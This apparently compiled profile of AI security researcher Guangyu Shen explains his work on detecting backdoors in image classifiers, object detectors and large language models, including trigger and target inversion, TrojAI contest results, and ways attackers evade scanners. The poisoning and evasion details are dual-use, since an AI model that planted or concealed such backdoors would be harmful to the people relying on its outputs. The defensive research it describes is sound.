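# Guangyu Shen: AI security research at Purdue University and the move to Google DeepMind

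## Education, collaborators and career

Guangyu Shen, who also goes by Noah, is a computer scientist working on the security of AI models. Shen joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a research scientist in September 2026 to work on frontier safety mitigations, which means finding and preventing unintended behaviour in the most capable models. Shen previously completed a doctorate at Purdue University in Indiana under Xiangyu Zhang, a professor of computer science. Shen's professional home page, *Guangyu (Noah) Shen*, lists sixteen selected papers. Nine concern backdoor attacks, and most of those are about detecting a backdoor in a model that someone else has trained.

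### Backdoors and the search for them

Suppose a company buys a model to read traffic signs for its cars. The model is a classifier, which takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 80". Before training, somebody with access to the data added a small yellow sticker to a few hundred of the photographs and changed their labels to "speed limit 80". The trained model reads ordinary signs correctly, but it reads signs with a yellow sticker as "speed limit 80". This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, or trojan. The sticker is the trigger, and the label "speed limit 80" is the attack target. If the model gives that label to 97 of every 100 signs with the sticker, the attack success rate is 97%. A trigger can also be a fixed change to the whole picture, such as a filter, as Xiangyu Zhang of Purdue University points out.

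Ordinary testing will not reveal the backdoor to the buyer. The test consists of photographs with known answers, and because none of them shows the yellow sticker, the backdoored model does about as well on them as a clean one. The buyer also can't try out stickers until one works. A patch of only five by five pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, can take 256⁷⁵ forms, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, and it might sit anywhere on the sign. A backdoored model often reacts to similar patterns as well as the exact one, which helps, but not nearly enough for blind guessing to work.

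Backdoor scanning means deciding whether a trained model contains a backdoor without having seen any input that carries the trigger. Much of Shen's work does this by trigger inversion, which uses optimization to search for an input pattern that forces the model to give a particular output. For the sign reader, the scanner picks a label, places a random patch over a few clean photographs and runs the model. Because the buyer has the model's internal numbers, the scanner can calculate how to change each pixel of the patch slightly to make the chosen label more probable. It makes those changes, shrinks the patch where it can, and repeats the process, often hundreds of times.

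In a clean model, the search tends to end with a large patch, because the patch has to override the real sign. A tiny patch that turns nearly every sign into "speed limit 80" suggests that someone trained the model to respond to it. This isn't proof, because some backdoors, as Zhang's page also notes, exist naturally in models that nobody has tampered with. The attacker's chosen label is also unknown, so the scanner may have to repeat the search for each possible label, which takes more computation as the number of labels grows.

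### From Chengdu to Purdue and DeepMind

Shen studied software engineering at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC), in Chengdu, from 2014 to 2018. The earliest paper Shen lists on an older home page, *Guangyu Shen*, is from 2018 and is about brain-tumour segmentation, not security. Segmentation here means marking which pixels of a scan belong to a tumour. Shen, Yi Ding and three others combined a conditional random field, a statistical model that takes neighbouring pixels into account, with a neural network that labels each pixel.

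Shen then studied for a master's degree at Purdue's Polytechnic Institute from 2018 to 2020, and spent the summer of 2019 as a research intern at Columbia University with Junfeng Yang and Baishakhi Ray. A 2020 workshop paper by Shen, Chengzhi Mao, Yang and Ray, *Fooling Semantic Segmentation in One Step via Manipulating Nuisance Factors*, shows the turn to security. The task is again segmentation, but the aim is now to make the model get it wrong. Nuisance factors are properties of a picture, such as lighting, that should not affect the answer. This kind of attack changes only the input, whereas a backdoor attack corrupts the model before anyone uses it.

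Back at Purdue, Shen was a research assistant to Baijian Yang from August 2019 to January 2020. Yang, then an associate professor, worked on network security and machine learning, sometimes together. One of his 2019 papers, listed in *Baijian "Justin" Yang C.V*, converts network traffic records into images so that an image-recognition network can predict attacks from them.

In January 2020 Shen moved to Xiangyu Zhang's group in the computer science department, and began the Ph.D. there the same year. Shen spent the summers of 2023 and 2024 as an applied scientist intern at the AI laboratory of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. In 2025 Shen held Purdue's Bilsland Dissertation Fellowship. According to Purdue University's *Call for Applications* (2024), the fellowship gives outstanding candidates a salary and free tuition in their final year so that they can concentrate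 on finishing the dissertation. Shen completed the doctorate under Zhang and then joined DeepMind, where an early task was contributing to the safety and security report on the model Gemini 4 Argon.

Shen co-chaired the IEEE Trojan Removal Competition in 2022, reviewed for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) every year from 2022 to 2025, and sat on the programme committee of the ACM security conference CCS in 2025 and 2026. Shen also gave six guest lectures at five American universities between February 2024 and November 2025, four of them at the invitation of co-authors who had become professors elsewhere.

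### A software laboratory that took up AI

Zhang's group began with ordinary software, finding bugs and security holes and working out what went wrong after a crash or a break-in, and later took up neural networks. Zhang's teaching changed in the same way, from a course on software testing in spring 2019 to one on program analysis for deep learning that autumn and, by 2024, one called AI and Security, for which Shen was a teaching assistant. The group has 20 Ph.D. students and two postdoctoral researchers, according to Amazon Science's *Team PurCL*.

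The idea that a neural network is itself a program joins the two halves. In Purdue University's account of the group's projects, the neurons are the program's variables and the layers are its phases. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a threshold-like function that determines which values go forward. On this view, undesirable behaviour is a bug in the model, with causes such as biased training data, and decades of debugging experience ought to carry over. One of the group's techniques, Artificial Brain Stimulation, sets a single neuron to a range of values to test how the output responds, much as a programmer changes a variable by hand to see what happens.

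The comparison is limited because a programmer who traces a wrong value through a program eventually reaches a line of source code to read, while a network's weights have no written source. The closer comparison is with compiled software, which customers receive as machine instructions without the source code. Security analysts have long had to judge software in that form, and a buyer with a model file is in much the same position.

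*BEAGLE*, a 2023 paper by Cheng, Tao and colleagues including Shen, argues that backdoor attacks on models resemble traditional cyber attacks and therefore also call for forensics. Its method starts from a few captured inputs that contain triggers. The group also builds attacks. Shen co-authored *LOTUS* (2024), which presents a backdoor designed to evade detection, and a 2024 paper on planting backdoors in self-supervised learning, where a model learns from unlabeled data.

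### Who worked on what

Shen shares first authorship, as an equal contributor, on eleven papers. The co-first authors changed as the research subject did.

The first was Yingqi Liu, who shared lead authorship with Shen on five papers. Their 2021 paper on K-Arm optimization is about scanning image classifiers. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (2022) addresses triggers more complicated than a patch. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a dissertation that Zhang supervised, explains that the differencing is meant to separate an injected trigger's features from naturally occurring ones. The other three papers deal with language: *PICCOLO* (2022), a 2022 paper on constrained optimization, and an unpublished manuscript on hardening language models against backdoors. Liu finished the Ph.D. in 2023 and is a research scientist at Microsoft.

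Siyuan Cheng came next, also with five papers. *Django* (2023) and *ODSCAN* (2024) are methods for finding backdoors in object detectors, models that find and name the things in a picture. *UNIT* (2024) weakens a backdoor instead of detecting it. The last two papers concern large language models. *BAIT* (2025) is a backdoor scanner, and the other is a method for jailbreaking, or getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Cheng had already co-authored the K-Arm paper, and in September 2022 joined the group's work on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme with a public contest in detecting backdoored models. In *Siyuan Cheng*, Cheng reports currently being a Ph.D. student under Zhang, and Amazon Science lists Cheng on the group's 2025 and 2026 teams for a contest in the security of AI coding assistants.

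Shen's partner on the eleventh, *ASTRA* (2025), which looks for ways to make AI coding assistants misbehave, is Xiangzhe Xu, another of Zhang's Ph.D. students. Xu approaches AI as a software engineer and, in *Xiangzhe (Alex) Xu*, describes the goal as extending software engineering to systems that people build on top of AI models. Shen is also sole first author on *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026), about language models' awareness of their own backdoors, and on *AuthGuard* (2026), about detecting deepfakes. *AuthGuard* is the only one of the sixteen selected papers without Xiangyu Zhang as an author.

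Zhuo Zhang, just as frequent a co-author in the later years, had a background in analysing compiled programs. Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2025) announced a talk by Zhuo Zhang on a method that assigns probabilities to what a program might be doing when missing source code leaves this uncertain. According to the announcement, the method had already found critical flaws in widely used systems. Zhuo Zhang, Shen and others combined program analysis with AI security in *PELICAN* (2023), which studies backdoors that arise without any attacker in models trained to analyse compiled code. They also worked together on extracting withheld answers from language models (2024), on *BAIT* and on *ASTRA*. Zhuo Zhang's curriculum vitae, *Zhuo Zhang*, lists five years as a research assistant at Purdue, followed in June 2023 by a postdoctoral post with Xiangyu Zhang. According to Columbia Engineering's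 *Zhuo Zhang*, Zhuo Zhang became an assistant professor of computer science at Columbia in 2026.

Guanhong Tao is one of two other people who co-authored all ten of the papers that Shen led jointly with Liu or Cheng. According to Purdue University's *Guanhong Tao*, he entered the department in autumn 2017 and was publishing with Liu, Ma and Zhang on attacks against neural networks by 2018. Tao also led several papers that Shen co-authored. One improves the optimization inside trigger inversion. Another, *Model Orthogonalization* (2022), hardens a classifier by increasing the distance between its classes, so that a picture must be changed more before the classifier gives it a different label. Tao is now an assistant professor at the University of Utah, where Shen lectured to his students in 2024 and 2025. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Guanhong Tao*, he argues that AI systems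 need validation and verification just as conventional software does.

The other is Shiqing Ma, who completed a Ph.D. with Zhang in 2019, before Shen arrived. Ma worked on the papers from outside Purdue, first as an assistant professor at Rutgers University and then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which lists Ma as teaching a course on systems for deep learning in spring 2026. Ma's move explains why Xiangyu Zhang's curriculum vitae (2024) calls their TrojAI team Purdue-Rutgers in its earlier years and Purdue-UMass later. The team also had an industrial partner, first called Perspecta and later Peraton. The programme's report (Carney, Canal and colleagues, 2026) lists Zhang and Shen as part of Peraton's team.

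## Finding backdoors in image, text and object-detection models, 2020–2024

### TrojAI and its scoring

Zhang's group tested most of its early scanners in TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the programme's contest. The organizers trained 19,264 models for the programme, roughly half of them with backdoors, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

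In each round, the organizers published one set of models, saying which had backdoors, and kept a test set hidden on a NIST server. Teams sent in a program, which NIST ran on the hidden models without an internet connection. The program had to return the probability that each model contained a backdoor.

The TrojAI organizers first ranked entries by cross-entropy loss. The target for round 1 was a loss below 0.3465, half the loss from answering 50% every time, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor produces a loss of 2.3, and giving it 99% produces a loss of 4.6. Teams soon learned to limit how close their probabilities came to 0% or 100%. The organizers eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on whether backdoored models receive higher probabilities than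 clean ones.

### Too many searches

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 scanner by Wang and colleagues, searches for a trigger for each label and then checks whether any trigger is exceptionally small. If the trigger works on pictures of every class, scanning a model with N labels takes N searches. But an attacker can plant a backdoor that works on only one class, so that a yellow sticker makes the model read a stop sign as "speed limit 80" but doesn't affect how it reads other signs. To find such a backdoor, the scanner has to try every pair of a victim class and a target label, which takes another N(N−1) searches. The total is N², which is 529 for a model with 23 classes and a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photo dataset.

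In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) report that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class model from TrojAI's round 2 in 15 hours. The round allowed 24 hours for 144 models, or ten minutes each.

Wang and colleagues had proposed a shortcut of running ten steps of every search and then continuing only those with the smallest triggers so far. But the search for the attacker's label often starts slowly. In one backdoored model from round 2, the trigger for that label was still larger than most after ten steps, so the shortcut dropped that label's search. Across rounds 1 to 4, the shortcut classified 58% of models correctly, compared with about half for guessing.

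### How K-Arm works

K-Arm, the method in the 2021 paper, is named after a problem about a gambler with K slot machines, or "arms". The gambler has to divide a limited number of coins between trying all the machines and playing the one that has paid best. In K-Arm, each arm is a search for a trigger, and the coins are computing time.

A trigger consists of a pattern of colour values and a mask of numbers from 0 to 1 that set how much of the pattern shows. If a pixel of the sign has the value 200, the pattern has 40 and the mask has 0.75, the new value is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 40 = 80. The trigger's size is the sum of the mask's values. The optimizer adjusts the pattern and mask to make the target label more probable while keeping the size down. A round of the search ends when it finds a smaller trigger than before that still works on more than 99% of the clean pictures, or after ten passes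 over the pictures without finding one.

K-Arm first runs two of these rounds for every arm, as a warm-up. After that it runs one arm at a time. It picks the arm at random 30% of the time, and otherwise takes the arm with the highest score:

score = (first size − current size) ÷ seconds spent + 100,000 ÷ current size

An arm scores higher the faster its trigger is shrinking and the smaller the trigger already is. The formula printed in the paper reverses the first term, giving current size minus first size, which would lower an arm's score when its trigger shrinks. The formula above uses the opposite sign because the paper's text clearly treats fast shrinking as favourable.

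Suppose one trigger has shrunk from 3,000 to 1,500 in 20 seconds, and another from 1,100 to 1,000 in the same time. The larger trigger scores 75 + 66.7, or about 142, and the smaller one scores 5 + 100, or 105. K-Arm continues with the larger trigger because it is shrinking much faster. Later, when no trigger is shrinking much, K-Arm chooses by size. If the smallest trigger ends up below 300, K-Arm reports a backdoor.

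Continuing past the warm-up helps. In samples of 100 backdoored models from each round, the attacker's label had the smallest trigger in 60–70% of models after the warm-up and in around 90% by the end. In the other 10% or so, it never had the smallest trigger.

Even warming up 529 arms is slow, so K-Arm drops the unpromising ones first. A model trained on many relabelled pictures learns a weak link between ordinary signs and the attacker's label, so that label tends to rank high among the wrong answers even on clean pictures. K-Arm keeps a label only if it is in the top quarter of the model's ranking for at least 65% of the clean pictures. For a pair of classes, the requirement is 90% of the victim class's pictures. On ImageNet models, this pre-screening cut 1,000 labels to 20.

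### Natural features that look like triggers

Natural triggers can arise when two classes look alike. One clean model from round 4 had two similar signs among its classes. A small pattern resembling the central symbol of one sign made the model mistake the other sign for it, and a pattern of about the same size caused the reverse mistake.

A planted backdoor usually works in one direction only. If an attacker trains a model only to turn "stop" into "speed limit 80", the reverse takes a much larger trigger. K-Arm therefore searches for triggers in both directions between a pair of classes and divides one direction's score by the other's. A high ratio suggests a planted trigger.

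Liu, Shen and their co-authors applied the same idea to the network's internal neurons with Ex-Ray, the method in their 2022 paper on symmetric feature differencing. Another scanner first proposes a trigger, say one that turns stop signs into "speed limit 80". Ex-Ray then finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between the two signs, make the model swap their labels. It also finds the neurons that account for the trigger's effect. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger only imitates an ordinary difference between the signs, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. By the Purdue team's own account in the final report by Reese and colleagues, Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of Artificial Brain Stimulation, the group's earlier scanner, by 17–41%.

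### How well K-Arm did

Shen and colleagues compared the methods on the published models from the first four rounds. They left out models with filter triggers because some of the other scanners could not handle those triggers. The table gives accuracy and average time per model for rounds 2 to 4.

| Method | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | unfinished after 30,000 s | unfinished after 30,000 s | unfinished after 30,000 s |
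| Neural Cleanse with shortcut | 51%, 3,708 s | 58%, 3,483 s | 55%, 3,210 s |
| Artificial Brain Stimulation | 62%, 1,527 s | 71%, 1,435 s | 79%, 525 s |
| K-Arm alone | 76%, 1,957 s | 79%, 1,740 s | 82%, 1,624 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 75%, 141 s | 79%, 166 s | 80%, 111 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | 89%, 341 s | 91%, 291 s | 89%, 204 s |

Pre-screening accounts for most of the speed, and the symmetry check for most of the gain in accuracy over K-Arm alone. The team used 40 of the round 2 models to help choose the settings, which may make the results look slightly better than they are. But on NIST's hidden models, which included filter triggers, K-Arm had a ROC-AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 in all four rounds. In a small ImageNet test with triggers that work on every class, it classified all 14 models correctly at under four minutes per model, while Neural Cleanse took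 about 61 hours per model and got 71% right.

The authors also tested whether an attacker could evade K-Arm's pre-screening. They trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with a penalty that held down the target label's score on clean pictures. A moderate penalty cut K-Arm's detection accuracy from 100% to 70%, and a stronger one cut it to 40%. The penalties also reduced the models' ordinary accuracy from 80% to 71% and 66%, respectively, which a buyer might notice. The test used only ten models and targeted only the pre-screening. The authors left open how an attacker might evade the rest of K-Arm.

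### Why words are harder than pixels

Trigger inversion suits images because an optimizer can adjust pixel values gradually, which it can't do with words. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Changing those numbers slightly may push the model closer to the attacker's label, but usually no token has the resulting numbers.

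*Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces DBS, a method for natural language processing (NLP) models that lets the search for a trigger pass through mixtures of words. For each position in the trigger, DBS gives a weight to every one of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary of BERT, a language model from Google, and feeds the model the weighted average of their embeddings. The weights can change smoothly, but by the end one token should have nearly all the weight, since only then has the search found something an attacker could type.

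A function called softmax turns the raw weights into shares that add up to 100%, and a setting called the temperature controls how unequal the shares are. If there are only two tokens, with raw weights of 2 and 1, their shares are 73% and 27% at temperature 1, and 98% and 2% at temperature 0.25.

Neither a high nor a low temperature works on its own. At a high temperature, the search easily finds mixtures that fool even a clean model, because the model was never trained on blends of thousands of words. At a low temperature, the search settles on real tokens but tends to get stuck on ones that don't trigger anything.

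DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and halves it whenever the loss of the current mixture is below a set bound. If the loss is above the bound, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, randomly perturbs the weights and searches again. DBS can use the loss this way because a real trigger must have a very small loss at every temperature, so a large loss means the search is in the wrong place. In general, there is no way to tell whether an optimizer has found the best solution or only the best one nearby.

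Shen and colleagues tested DBS on models from three TrojAI rounds. On the test sets, its accuracy in detecting backdoors was 0.954 for models that judge whether a review is positive or negative, 0.916 for models that pick out names and 0.905 for models that answer questions. The best of four other methods scored 0.854, 0.897 and 0.783, so DBS's lead was largest for question answering and smallest for names. DBS took three to ten minutes per model.

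A reconstructed trigger can also help remove the backdoor. The team put the trigger DBS found into clean sentences and trained the model to stop giving the attacker's answer. Across 60 models, this cut average attack success rates from 96% or more to between 3% and 9%, and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Some attacks use a sentence structure or a set of synonyms as the trigger instead of fixed words. DBS detected these with 95% and 100% accuracy, in tests with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models. It reached 87.5% on SOS, an attack that trains the model to react only when every word of the trigger is present, but this required a different loss cut-off, which a buyer who doesn't know the attack would have no reason to choose. The team also tested models trained to keep the trigger's loss from becoming very small. Detection accuracy stayed at 80% or more until the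 attack success rate fell to about 80%. When the team pushed further, accuracy dropped to 55–65%, but by then the trigger worked only about half the time.

PICCOLO, from the same year, also replaces a fixed word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. It collects words that are likely to be part of a trigger, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger, and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them. This helps with long triggers, where a search may find only one or two of the right words, so the reconstructed phrase has little effect. The team tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, 1,932 of them with backdoors, and reports a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 and first place in rounds 6 and 7 in its account for Reese and colleagues.

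### Object detectors

An object detector draws a labelled box around each thing it finds, so a trigger might change one label, move a box or make an object disappear. The model also evaluates many possible boxes, which further increases the number of searches. Existing scanners took 50 hours on average to scan a model from TrojAI's round 10, which had a ten-minute limit.

Shen and Cheng led two papers on finding backdoors in object detectors, *Django* (2023), whose full title describes its technique as Gaussian focus calibration, and *ODSCAN* (2024). ODSCAN first picks a few likely pairs of victim and target classes. It then places a trigger near a victim object, tries for a few steps to change every box to the target class, and concentrates on the boxes that respond most. It restricts the trigger to a polygon-shaped patch, which someone could realistically attach to a physical object. The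 hardest part is deciding whether the model has a backdoor, because some attackers train the model to respond only to one exact patch. A reconstructed patch may then work only 50–70% of the time, and clean models also have patches that work more than half the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence scores for the boxes. The team reported an average accuracy of 0.94 on 594 models, 290 of them with backdoors, against 0.61 for methods it had adapted from image classifiers.

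### Fourteen first places

Shen lists first place in 14 of TrojAI's 20 rounds. An older page by Shen names twelve of them (rounds 1 to 4, 6 to 10, 12, 13 and 15), and the other two are later rounds on large language models. However, the K-Arm paper reports first place in rounds 1 and 3 but second place in rounds 2 and 4.

Shen's tally is for the whole team, while the ranks in the paper are for K-Arm alone. In round 2, the leading entry had a loss of 0.32 and K-Arm had 0.35. In round 4, the losses were 0.32 and 0.33. The team's best entries in those rounds also had losses of 0.32, so K-Arm probably came second to another of the team's entries. This did happen in round 10, when ODSCAN finished behind a customized version of itself.

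The table of trigger-inversion results in the final report by Reese and colleagues fits the tally fairly well but can't confirm it, because it gives scores without ranks and leaves out teams that used other methods. Among the teams in the table, Purdue had the lowest cross-entropy loss in every round from 2 to 9 except round 5, which is also missing from Shen's list. But in round 4 a team from the research institute SRI International had a better ROC-AUC than Purdue, 0.93 to 0.90, so the later scoring rule might have produced a different winner.

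The choice of test models also matters. After round 1, NIST ran the successful entries on another hidden set. On that set, a team called IceTorch had a loss of 0.225, compared with 0.281 for Shen's team, then competing as Perspecta. NIST warns on its *Results* page that a score applies only to the data set used to compute it and does not show how good a detector is in general.

### The programme's verdict on trigger inversion

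Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contest, especially as models grew larger. It gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers without running the model. It is much faster but loses accuracy on large models, and it produces only a probability that the model has a backdoor, whereas trigger inversion can produce a possible trigger to test.

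The method assumes that the trigger is small and works consistently, but an attacker can choose a larger or less consistent one. It can also fail when several triggers lead to the same label, or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. GRASP, a technique for strengthening backdoor attacks, interferes with the search by altering how sharply the model's output changes around the trigger. According to the final report, it evades gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor easier to find by other means. Even when the assumptions hold, the searches need a lot of computation and careful tuning, which makes them hard to use on very large models or when someone needs an immediate answer.

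## Finding backdoors in large language models, 2024–2026

A scanner for a classifier can try each label in turn, because the attack target has to be one of them. A large language model writes free text, so the attack target could be any sentence. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a seven-token target such as "Micheal! He is the best" is one of 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, possibilities.

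### Why trigger inversion stalls

If the target is unknown, a scanner could try to find it and the trigger together. *BAIT* (2025), by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, describes one such search, which adjusts a trigger until the model gives the same next token for every prompt, takes that token as the start of the target, and moves on to the following token. But the trigger must also keep producing all the earlier tokens, so a change that helps with the fifth can undo the first four.

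The team tried this on a backdoored Llama 2 model, using DBS and three other search methods. After 1,000 updates, the loss was around 4.5 for all four methods, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

### How BAIT works

BAIT searches for the attack target rather than the trigger, an approach the team calls target inversion. It relies on the way language models learn to predict each token from everything before it, including the earlier tokens of their own reply. An attacker who trains a model to answer a trigger with "Send your password now" also teaches it that "password" follows "Send your". If someone starts the model's reply with "Send", the rest may follow without the trigger.

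Shen and colleagues prove a theorem about how probable the rest is, using two assumptions. The trigger and the target occur only in the poisoned training examples, and after training the average probability of the correct next token is about the same at every position in a reply. The proof uses Bayes' rule. Once a reply has begun with the target's first words, it is much more likely to match a poisoned example than an ordinary one, so the model continues much as if the trigger were there. The result is an approximate lower bound:

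Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) ÷ [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m)) ÷ (V−1)]

Q(t) is the average probability of the target's t-th token, given an arbitrary prompt and the target's earlier tokens. The share of poisoned training examples is ε, the reply length in tokens is m, and the vocabulary size is V. The average probability of the whole target when the trigger is present is α, and β is the equivalent for ordinary replies. For a Llama 3 model with 1% poisoned examples, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 at every position after the first. Real probabilities can fall below the bound because ordinary text may share words with the target.

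The theorem doesn't cover the first token, so BAIT has to try every token in the vocabulary. It adds each one to the end of 20 clean prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds the most likely token and repeats. It stops after 20 tokens, or earlier if the model ends its reply. The text's Q-score is the average probability of the tokens chosen this way. If the highest Q-score from any first token is above 0.9, BAIT reports a backdoor.

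The following example uses invented probabilities and only three prompts: requests for the capital of Peru, a way to remove a coffee stain and an explanation of rainbows. The scanner is testing "Send" as the first token.

| Reply so far | Likeliest next token | Peru | Stain | Rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | your | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Send your | password | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
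| Send your password | now | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Send your password now | end of reply | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The Q-score is (0.92 + 0.98 + 0.96 + 0.98) ÷ 4 = 0.96, so BAIT reports a backdoor. If the scanner tries "The" instead, the model might assign a probability of 0.9 to "capital" after the Peru prompt and 0.6 to "best" after the stain prompt. Each word is likely after its own prompt but very unlikely after the others, so their average probabilities across the prompts are only about 0.3 and 0.2.

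Twenty prompts are sometimes too few for a reliable average. The team planted the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" in a Llama 2 model. Over 20 prompts, the average probability of "have" after "We" was 0.17, lower than the 0.26 for "are". A simpler version of BAIT therefore selected "are", generated a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the average probability of "have" settled at 0.68.

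BAIT handles this by measuring the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is low when one token dominates and high when many share the probability. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, BAIT takes the likeliest token. If it is 1.0 or more, BAIT drops the starting token and tries another. In between, it looks one step past each of the five likeliest tokens and keeps the one with the most probable successor. In the kidnapping example, "are" leads to "looking" with a probability of 0.17, while "have" leads to "kidnapped" with 0.99, so BAIT chooses "have". The paper reports an entropy of 0.65 for this step. But if the largest probability is 0.26, the printed formula gives at least 1.3 with natural logarithms, so BAIT would have dropped the starting token. The software presumably calculates entropy differently.

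The entropy rule mainly saves time. In a test on two groups of ten models, checking five tokens at every step gave a ROC-AUC of 1.00 but took more than 50 minutes per model. The entropy rule kept the score at 1.00 and cut the time to 9 to 12 minutes. Always taking the most likely token scored only 0.70 and 0.80 on the two groups.

### How well BAIT did

The team tested BAIT on 153 models, 150 open and three closed, according to the published paper. Hasan and Hossain (2026) cite the same total in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. Reese and colleagues give 125, which leaves out 20 larger models and eight models for testing newer attacks.

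The main comparison covers 122 of the open models, about half of them with backdoors. BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, while five search methods that the team adapted to look for trigger and target together averaged 0.61. BAIT took 13 minutes per model on average, and the others took 15 to 32 minutes. BAIT's running time depends heavily on vocabulary size. It needed about five minutes for the Llama 2 models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Google's Gemma models, which have 256,000.

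BAIT also classified all 20 larger models correctly, in roughly 55 to 95 minutes each. For each of four newer attacks, the team made one backdoored and one clean model. The backdoored models had Q-scores between 0.91 and 0.94, and the clean ones between 0.23 and 0.57.

The closed models came from OpenAI, whose customers could train them further but not see their weights. The team planted a backdoor in each of three models by training it on 200 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. OpenAI revealed the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT still gave all three models Q-scores above 0.99 and recovered two of the targets exactly. The third target was "Micheal! He is the best!", which BAIT recovered as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" Three clean OpenAI models scored well below the threshold. BAIT needs token probabilities, so it can't scan a service that returns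 only text.

The team also trained models to evade BAIT. This worked only when the attacker altered a large share of the training data, which made the model worse at ordinary tasks and sometimes set off the backdoor without its trigger. BAIT assumes that a backdoor makes the model produce a fixed text, so it does not cover backdoors that change the model's behaviour in other ways.

### The TrojAI language-model rounds

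According to the Purdue team's account in the TrojAI report, BAIT won both of the contest's language-model rounds. These appear to be two revisions of round 19, and the team reports a ROC-AUC of 1.00 for BAIT in each. The team developed BAIT during the first revision and entered it in the second without tuning.

The results table by Reese and colleagues has only one set of scores for round 19 and doesn't specify the revision. Purdue and SRI both have a ROC-AUC of 1.00, but SRI has the lower cross-entropy loss, 0.28 against 0.32. Both teams therefore ranked every backdoored model above every clean one, and SRI gave slightly more confident probabilities. Always giving the right answer a probability of 73% would produce a loss of about 0.32, and 76% would produce about 0.28. Purdue could have won on ROC-AUC only if something else broke the tie or the scores differed in the other revision.

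Perfect scores in this round are weak evidence of success on harder cases. Among the 12 models that Purdue describes, the backdoored ones all had random sentences as triggers and targets, which suits BAIT well. Reese and colleagues still call backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, because an attacker could use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

### Tests by other groups

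Shen and colleagues have published BAIT's code and 91 test models, and other researchers have since tried the scanner on their own models. In the hardest test so far, reported in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained 84 code-writing models, each with about seven billion parameters, to produce insecure code. Some did so only after a trigger, and others in any suitable context. The researchers gave BAIT the first token of the target text, which it would normally have to find. BAIT recovered the target in 36 of the 84 models (42.9%), stopped without an answer for 24, and produced the wrong text for the other 24.

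One reason is that a program can do the same insecure thing with different variable names and file names. The model may reliably produce the attacker's code, but no single sequence of tokens stays probable across prompts. Ordinary code causes the opposite problem because so much of it is predictable. After the word "month", for example, a clean model may list the months whatever the prompt, and BAIT can flag that list as an attack target. In full scans for three kinds of security flaw, BAIT raised false alarms on 70% of clean models on average. Yan and colleagues used a Q-score threshold of 0.85 instead of 0.9 to get the best results from BAIT.

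Their own scanner, CodeScan, also tries each possible first token, but compares the structure of the resulting programs. It replaces names and constants with placeholders and groups the programs line by line. If one structure dominates, CodeScan uses another language model, GPT-5 mini, to check whether the code contains a particular security flaw. When given the first token, CodeScan recovered the target in 82 of the 84 models. In full scans, it found all the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 7% of clean ones.

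CodeScan has an advantage in this comparison because the user tells it which flaws to look for, so Yan and colleagues also tested BAIT with the same language model checking its results. The false alarms on clean models disappeared, but BAIT then found only 17–30% of the poisoned models, depending on the flaw. Its main difficulty with code is therefore recovering the target.

Microsoft researchers took a different approach in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Language models memorize some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and has it generate text with 510 settings. It then collects recurring text fragments and tests whether any acts as a trigger. A real trigger tends to make the output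 more predictable and very different from the usual reply. It also shifts the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, so that the rest of the prompt draws little on the trigger.

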